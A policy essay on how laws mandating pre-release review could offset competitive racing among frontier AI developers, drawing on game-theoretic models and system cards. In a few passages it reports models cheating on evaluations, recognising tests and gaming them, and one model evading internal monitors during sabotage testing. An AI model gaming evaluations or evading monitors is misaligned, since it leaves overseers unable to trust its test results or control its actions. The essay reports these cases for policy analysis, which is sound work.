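# Regulation as a counterweight to competitive pressure on pre-release review of AI, and the tradeoffs of mandating process

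## What pre-release review is, and four ways the law can reach it

Pre-release review is the testing, risk assessment and decision-making that an AI developer does before it releases a model outside the company. The debate over it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of this review themselves, on their own schedules, while competing to release models first. Developers say this competition pushes them to cut the review short.

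One proposed remedy is a process mandate, a law that requires every developer to assess a model's risks, document the assessment and follow its own procedures, so that no company loses ground by taking the time. This raises two separate questions. Would the duty give developers more time for review? And should the law mandate process rather than a particular safeguard, a measured level of safety or payment for harm? Even if the duty slowed every company down, the companies might spend the extra weeks on paperwork.

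### From trained model to release

Review starts before training ends. Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and test several of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September, describes this process in detail. Some of the tests used a "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens scores badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions correctly, so testing only the version that refuses would understate what a determined user could extract.

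Capability tests measure whether the model could do something dangerous. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Specialists in biological defence also worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists with doctorates and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.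 The graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant pathologists. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it should treat the model as having reached CB-1 and that the model had not reached CB-2.

Red teaming is the adversarial part of the review, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and also check whether the model oversteps its instructions without being provoked. Engineers then fix the problems, and the repaired version needs testing again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules, meaning that with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of Astra's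 development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It retested the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and began a new wave of attacks. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone has to decide when to stop testing, because the process has no set end and another round might always find something.

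Outside testers also take part, on terms the developer sets. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task would take a human if the model had a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns readers not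 to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

Pre-release tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. More time alone does not fix this, but designing a test that a model cannot recognise or game presumably takes longer than rerunning an old one.

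### The documents and the decision

Two kinds of document frame the work. A safety framework comes first. It is the developer's published statement of which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. The fullest specification of what belongs in one is the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted and which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with EU law. A signatory's framework has to set out:

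- the points in development that trigger extra tests;
- the tiers of risk, and the criteria for calling a risk acceptable;
- the safeguards that each tier would require;
- the dates by which the company expects to reach the next tier;
- who inside the company answers for what.

The format was settled enough by August 2025 for METR (2025) to release a fill-in template.

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes the tests, their results and the safeguards, and may run to 200 pages. OpenAI published a short summary with Astra's card for people who will not read a document that long. An outsider can compare the card, which reports what the company did, with the framework, which states in advance what the company will do. Much of what a process mandate can enforce depends on that comparison.

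The developer then decides whether to release the model, and the decision is seldom a simple yes or no. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the model pass certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a weaker one. The more permissive Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users. A developer may also release a model whose tests found problems. On the day Astra came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI weighed that against better results elsewhere and released the model. The EU code formalises the same judgment. Developers must identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable under criteria the developers write themselves, and,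 if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

### Which steps take calendar time

Automated tests mostly need computing power, so a company in a hurry can run many of them at once. Work that depends on people is harder to speed up. It takes days or weeks to recruit virologists, to run an uplift trial (an experiment on how much further people get with the model than without it), to give outsiders time to learn an unfamiliar system, or to fix the problems they find and test the fixes. Spending more money shortens this only a little. Much of this work also happens late, when the model is nearly final and a launch date may already be set. If a company cuts or shortens anything under pressure, it will most likely be these steps.

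Published figures suggest that outside testers can get little time with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these figures from system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the result. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Many developers never disclose how long outsiders had, so these cases do not provide an industry average.

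A review can be short for reasons other than time pressure. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That may well be sensible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company dropped a test because it expected to learn little or because it lacked time.

### Prescriptive rules, performance standards, process mandates and liability

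*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. A prescriptive rule governs the acting stage and specifies the measure the firm must take. A performance standard governs the output stage, setting the required result but letting the firm choose how to achieve it. A process mandate, which regulation scholars call management-based regulation, governs the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own risks and devise its own controls within the regulator's general criteria. Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is outside this scheme, and courts usually enforce it.

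Help with making a biological weapon makes the differences concrete. The rules below are illustrations and come from no statute.

| Instrument | A rule it might yield | When it acts | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Every developer must run a filter that blocks requests for laboratory protocols for the pathogens on a government list. | Before harm | Conduct |
| Performance standard | No developer may release a model that, in a supervised trial with harmless stand-ins, takes novices measurably further than web search does. | Before harm | Result, as a test measures it |
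| Process mandate | Before release, every developer must assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, record the assessment, and follow its own published procedure for that level of risk. | Before harm | Conduct |
| Liability | A developer whose model gave substantial help to the maker of a biological weapon must pay for the harm the weapon does. | After harm | Result, and often conduct too |

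Before release, regulators can't measure whether someone will use a model to build a weapon, which is the outcome that matters to the public. A performance standard therefore has to rest on a proxy, such as a trial or an expert rating, and proxies can be inconsistent. In Anthropic's red teaming, two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a score of zero. If a legal limit used that scale, whether a model met it would depend a good deal on who sat on the panel.

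Liability is mixed as well. Under strict liability, the developer pays if its model contributed to the harm, however careful the developer was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court examines the same tests and decisions that a process mandate covers, but years later and only if a disaster has occurred. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four counts: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability does badly on the second count for an engineered pandemic, since the damage could exceed what any company owns.

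The four can also be divided by how much of a danger they address. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, separates commands aimed at one contributor to a danger from commands aimed at the danger as a whole. The filter rule and the trial rule each cover a single path to the weapon, while a process mandate and liability cover every path, including ones the legislature never thought of. This breadth is much of the appeal of process mandates for AI. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that the technology is too varied and changes too fast to be regulated mainly by fixed rules. They add that a legislature can combine the instruments, with a few specific rules on top of a general duty to manage risk.

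### Weak and strong process mandates

The label covers laws that vary widely in strength. The weakest require a firm only to produce a document. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but lets them ignore the plans. A stronger version requires US meat processors to identify the points where contamination can occur, set limits, monitor them and keep records. Federal inspectors may read the records and take their own samples. Regulators can go further by requiring advance approval of the plan or third-party audits. For AI, a weak mandate would require a developer only to publish a safety framework, while a strong one would also require it to follow the framework, open its records to auditors and pay fines for departing from the framework.

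Coglianese and Lazer offer a simple model of when a duty to plan is enough, without a duty to carry out the plan. Planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net gain M. The firm learns M only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on its expectation, E(M). Without regulation, it plans if E(M) exceeds C, and follows through if M turns out to be positive. Suppose E(M) is below C but M would be positive. A duty to plan is then enough, because the firm discovers that the plan is worth carrying out and does so. If M is negative, the firm will plan as ordered but won't carry out the plan unless the expected penalty for not doing so (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases probably need both duties.

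If the law enforces only follow-through, firms have a reason to plan less or to hide what they learned. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework, but can write whatever framework it likes, has a reason to promise little.

In pre-release review, M is positive when the assessment finds a cheap filter that would spare the company a scandal, and negative when it shows that the system needs six more weeks of repairs and retests while a competitor launches. A duty to publish is enough to get the company to add the filter. Getting it to spend the six weeks requires either enforcement or a smaller loss from waiting, and the size of that loss depends partly on whether the competitor has to wait as well.

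## The case that a rule binding every developer lets each of them slow down

The case for a common rule starts from the fact that a developer loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. Even a company that wants to be careful, and believes its rivals do too, may cut its review short because it can't count on them to hold back.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), describing the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate" (quoted in Felstead's 2025 *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Companies could try to solve the problem by agreement, for instance by promising one another to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.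 But Felstead notes that agreements between rivals to restrict output are suspect under US antitrust law, and that even a small chance of prosecution may deter companies from making them. A statute avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree with each other, and it also binds any company that would have refused to sign.

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Their reasoning, as summarized in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, was that no company or country can slow things down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down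 now. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

The letter is better evidence of the problem than of a process mandate's ability to fix it. The signers did not ask for such a mandate, and it does not set the pace of a whole field. Some legislators seem to doubt that their own statutes will slow the race. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on developers to agree on a common pacing framework. They described coordinated pacing as "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

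### A worked example

Suppose two developers share a market worth 10, and careful review costs a developer 1. If both are careful, they split the market and each earns 5 − 1 = 4. If only one is fast, it takes 8 and leaves 2. Each fast developer also costs both companies an expected 2.5, perhaps through an accident that turns customers and governments against the whole industry. The lone fast developer therefore earns 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, and the careful one earns 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If both are fast, they split the market but bear the expected harm from both, so each earns 5 − 5 = 0.

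| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 4, B 4 | A −1.5, B 5.5 |
| A is fast | A 5.5, B −1.5 | A 0, B 0 |

A gains 1.5 by being fast, whatever B does. It gets 3 from extra sales and saves 1 on review, but bears 2.5 of the harm it causes. A doesn't count the other 2.5, which falls on B. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 0, when each could have had 4 if neither had been fast.

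An expected penalty above 1.5 for skipping review reverses this. With a penalty of 2, a developer whose rival is careful earns 3.5 by being fast and 4 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets −2 by being fast and −1.5 by being careful. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, and when both developers are careful, neither pays the penalty. Each is 4 better off than without the law, so each has a selfish reason to support the law.

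If regulators catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 15 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.5, and that is more than the entire market is worth. If they catch half, a fine just above 3 is enough. Inspection can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine, especially if the company couldn't pay a very large one.

The law also has to change how developers review their systems. Suppose a developer can comply by producing the required documents, which lowers its payoff by 0.2, without doing the substantive review. Scholars of regulation call this symbolic compliance. If the other developer is careful, hurrying then yields 5.3 and being careful yields 4. Both developers therefore hurry, and each ends up with −0.2, slightly worse than with no law.

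The developers need a rule to get what they both want only if each fast developer adds between 0.5 and 4 to each company's losses. Below 0.5, the two would earn more by both being fast than by both being careful, so they would not want a law. Above 4, each would be careful without one. The public may need a rule at lower levels of harm, because these payoffs leave out everyone except the two companies.

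### How many rivals, and what they know of each other

In the example, a developer is either careful or fast, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any level of caution in between. In its model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

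A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

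When none of the n teams knows any capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. As long as safety is incomplete, doubling the number of teams halves it.

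Armstrong and colleagues also model the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a team can use it to judge when taking risks will help it win. If all capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but in this second case it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

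The model has no regulator, but suppose a law requires every team to choose s = 1. All the scores fall, but their order stays the same if every team had chosen the same safety level before, and the winner's AI is safe. With five teams that don't know their capabilities, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.20. This argument for a common rule depends on a regulator being able to see s. In practice regulators see test reports, which may be weak evidence of how safe the AI is.

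### Companies that buy both speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats speed and safety as two uses of the same limited resources. A firm that puts money and staff into reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first has less of both for making it safe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

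Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off once the technology arrives. Dziuda explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A chief executive who warns of disaster while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere about both.

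If a firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. But a company that writes its own safety framework can usually rewrite it, which makes its commitment less credible. A law could make the commitment harder to withdraw.

Limits on resources are less reliable. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend enough of them on safety. A cap on computing power could then raise the risk by leaving a few large developers with less to spend on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk, and a cap looks better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in combining fewer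 competitors with more support for each. A process mandate that drained money from a handful of developers without making any of them wait might also raise the risk, by leaving them less to spend on safety.

### When a rule does nothing, or harm

Regulation is not useful in every race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy has earned others the most. A safe developer bears a cost in every round. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves v times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. In a short race for a very large prize, developers as a group do better by being safe if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/v, but copying leads them to be safe only if it exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). Regulation can therefore help when the probability is between these two values.

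If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these, developers would all be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that they act safely anyway, so a rule changes nothing. Below 33%, a rule makes them worse off because it delays a large prize to avoid a modest risk. With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the range in which developers act safely without a rule disappears.

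The advice changes if the prize is far off. Developers then depend mainly on what they earn along the way, and in some cases they are more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. That conclusion and the 33% threshold both measure welfare only by the developers' average payoff. A release that helped someone start an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the race. Counting that harm would justify regulation at a lower level of risk, though the model can't be used to calculate how much lower.

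### The pacing models of autumn 2026

Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow capability gains until safety research catches up. Several economists soon modeled the idea formally. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without any law. Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

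A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three ranges:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, in the strategies they study first;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
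- above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and all-out racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9. Two firms that start level would each earn 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.345 by racing (in units of their initial profit flow), so both prefer pacing. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm slightly ahead earns 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, so it races.

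In the worked example, a firm gains by being fast even when its rival is careful, so the penalty can never lapse. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that trusts its rival to pace would rather pace too. It mainly needs assurance, which a fairly mild law might provide if all firms could see that the others were complying. Nobody knows which situation AI developers are in. The model also covers only firms' profits. In its lowest range, both firms would lose from a rule that the public might still want.

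Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can improve its internal models before anyone notices, it builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. In the middle range, with a cap on how high the hazard can rise, pacing survives only if the delay in detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. A legal duty to disclose internal test results might serve the same purpose.

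Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, but in their model each team chooses its safety level once. Teams can't respond to what a rival does, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time and can punish a rival that speeds up. AI developers are closer to these firms, because they release models every few months and follow each other's releases closely. Disclosure probably encourages restraint if rivals will act on it, but it could still tempt a company that learns it is just behind to take more risk.

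*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a common rule with one developer's restraint, using a model in which three developers each choose how much of their computing power to put into making their AI more capable. Its starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, developers need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one developer adopted the same restraint, the others would slow down partway and the risk would still be 57%, so the lone developer would achieve 27% of what the common rule would.

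The gap comes from what each company counts when it weighs a delay. Gan asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing developer would need 8.3 points, because it bears only a third of the danger it adds and because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. That lower chance accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

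These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, a cut no government has proposed. The calculation also leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk only to 47%. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%.

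Gan's results are less encouraging for a rule that requires safety research but doesn't limit speed. If every developer must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. But the developers also race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls and outside audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He argues that the accord might lower risk but would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

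A process mandate is open to the same criticism unless the process takes time that nobody can skip. A minimum testing period before release would impose such a delay at one point in development. It would hold back the product and some of the revenue, but a company could keep training its next model while testers worked on the last one. That may be acceptable if the main worry is what customers do with a released model, but a testing period does much less about dangers that arise inside the company.

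The benefit of slowing down also depends on how developers use the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper on a single developer, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit of 12 months on total delay. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to it. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. If its productivity is much lower than assumed, a law could make every developer wait and still leave the final model too dangerous. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to weeks of pre-release review, which help if testers find problems that engineers can fix.

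### Whether developers mean it

When large companies ask for regulation in the name of safety, critics say they may really want fewer competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. An established developer can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over a large business, which a new developer lacks.

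In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita replies that when the same limits bind every company, each has less need to give up safety to keep up, which can be reason enough to want regulation. This holds even if companies are purely self-interested. In the worked example, each developer gains 4 from an enforced law, and the public gains too. It is also consistent for a developer to ask for a rule while continuing to race without one, since it would fall from 0 to −1.5 if it slowed down alone.

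The reply shows only that developers could have a sincere motive. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race with fewer firms is safer, so a rule that drove out small rivals could both raise the incumbents' profits and lower the risk of catastrophe. A company might sincerely believe in the safety benefit and also welcome the protection from competition. We can't tell from public statements of support, including the staff letter, which matters more to it.

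The kind of rule a company asks for is more informative. A developer that wants relief from the race needs a law that binds its strongest rivals, with inspection and penalties large enough to make speed unprofitable, and it should be willing to accept those penalties itself. In the example, a law that paperwork can satisfy leaves both developers at −0.2, so it gives them no relief. An incumbent could still benefit from it if the paperwork kept a third company out of the market. Lobbying for strict duties with weak enforcement, or for fixed costs that fall mainly on newcomers, would therefore support the critics. But if a company lobbied for inspectors to have access to its own unreleased models, that would be hard to explain as an attempt to shut out smaller rivals.

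## The case for requiring documented process instead of results

A rule can relieve competitive pressure on developers only if it binds all of them. The most direct requirement would be a limit on the risk a released model may pose. Supporters of process mandates reply that no regulator can yet write such a rule for frontier models, or tell whether a developer has met it. A regulator can, however, check whether the developer looked for a danger before release, recorded what it found and did what it had promised.

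### When regulators should mandate process

Coglianese and Lazer argue that because making and enforcing rules costs money, the best kind of rule depends on how hard it is to measure the results the public cares about, and on how much firms differ from one another or change over time. If research and monitoring were free, any kind of rule would work, because a government could write an endlessly detailed list of safeguards and revise it whenever the technology changed.

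| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescriptive rule | Process mandate |

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a firm can usually work out how to make its own operations safe more cheaply than the government can. The firm has little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit, or to share it, unless the law requires it.

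Frontier developers differ from one another less than firms do in the industries this theory is based on. The US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants. Bengio and colleagues observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that only a dozen companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that most frameworks concentrate on the same few dangers. A regulator could get to know each of a dozen companies and could even approve each plan in advance, which Coglianese and Lazer consider too expensive where there are many sites and few inspectors.

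The speed at which AI changes is a much better reason to mandate process. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that within four years, models went from hardly being able to produce a sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading developers. A list of safeguards drawn up for the earlier models would barely apply to the later ones. But a company's own plan becomes outdated just as quickly, so this argument supports a process mandate only if the mandate includes a duty to keep the plan current.

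Developers know more than regulators about their own models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe that developers have the fullest information about what their models can do and what could go wrong. Unlike a factory manager, who knows the machinery from daily use, a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand the technology. Much of the developers' advantage is access to the unreleased model, and a law could give others some of that access.

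Frontier models fit the theory best in how hard their safety is to measure. No laboratory test can show that a chemical plant is safe, and accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. An epidemic started with a model's help would be rarer still, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from a year without one. Regulators are left with tests before release, but Bommasani and colleagues judged in 2025 that the methods were immature, with no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus, because the technology keeps changing.

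This difficulty affects process mandates too. Coglianese and Lazer concede that when results are hard to measure, good management may also be hard to recognise. An inspector who can't tell whether a model is dangerous may not be able to tell a good virology test from a poor one. The inspector can still check whether the developer ran a test, who ran it and how long they had. Those checks can catch a developer that did no testing, but probably not one that tested badly.

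A law can add a narrow measure of results to its process requirements where that measure is reliable. US meat regulators set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* on top of each plant's own safety plan. They don't rely on the limits alone, because laboratories test only a few samples and the meat sometimes ships before the results come back.

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum apply the same reasoning to AI in general. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which protect drivers only if the builders know where the road goes. For example, a model banned from using race as a variable can still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and a blunt ban may stop its developer from finding and fixing the problem.

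Supporters of requiring documented process compare it to a leash, which lets the technology move while somebody keeps hold of it. A company would record what its system is for, how it could fail and whom it could harm. Its engineers would then follow internal procedures for reducing those risks, check whether they worked and revise them. Regulators could inspect the records. If a system had already caused trouble, or could do great harm, regulators could require more frequent monitoring or approve the company's plan themselves.

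One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was or whether she would cross the car's path. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. But the car also had a human supervisor, who was allegedly watching television on her phone. A procedure that requires a supervisor doesn't guarantee that the supervisor pays attention, and Coglianese and Crum accept that firms will follow procedures only superficially unless somebody audits them.

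Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI products, from cars to social media to hiring software. A law on frontier models covers far fewer products, although each has a huge range of uses. The few fixed rules they would add cover well-understood dangers. One might require a chatbot to point users to a crisis line when they ask how to harm themselves. Another could cover requests for certain pathogen protocols. Requiring a documented process is most useful for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

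### How a duty to document could protect review

Writing things down doesn't by itself make a model safer, so the case for a process mandate depends on whether it would change what a company does before a launch. It might do so in at least four ways.

The simplest argument for requiring a documented process is that it makes companies consider questions they might otherwise ignore. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm skips planning that it doesn't expect to pay for itself. A legal duty to plan removes that choice and makes managers consider a subject they weren't thinking about. The leading developers already test for biological and cyber risks, so the duty should have a larger effect at companies that don't, and on questions no developer has asked.

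How hard a company must look for risks depends on how the rule is worded. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analyses drafts of the EU's rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Schuett would count a risk as known if the company could have learned of it with reasonable effort, and would require more effort to foresee risks with greater potential impact. This would make it hard for a developer to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Schuett would also consider a company's procedures implemented only if the relevant employees understand and follow them. The same reading would make sense for frontier models, though the rule was not written for them.

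For this to work, someone competent has to ask the question while the answer can still affect the release, and the company must not profit from ignorance. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how a company might profit from it. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, planning is worth −$100,000 and the firm won't do it voluntarily. A duty to plan gets the firm to start, but the firm still has a reason to avoid looking where it might find an expensive measure. An AI developer in this position might run the automated tests and skip the uplift trial.

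A documented procedure can also give safety staff a legal ground for delay. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A safety lead can therefore object that a release in breach of the framework would be illegal, not just unwise, and a chief executive who wants to launch before a competitor will find that objection harder to overrule. Anthropic (2025) made a similar point about whole companies when it endorsed the bill, warning that without the law developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

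This is an inference from how companies usually treat legal risk, since outsiders rarely see the meetings where a required process would matter. It holds only if the company has not yet completed a step in the procedure, the penalty is large enough to worry the people who want to launch, and those people don't control how the rules are interpreted. A required process could also backfire, because once every listed step is complete, anyone who wants another week for a problem that isn't on the list may find it harder to get.

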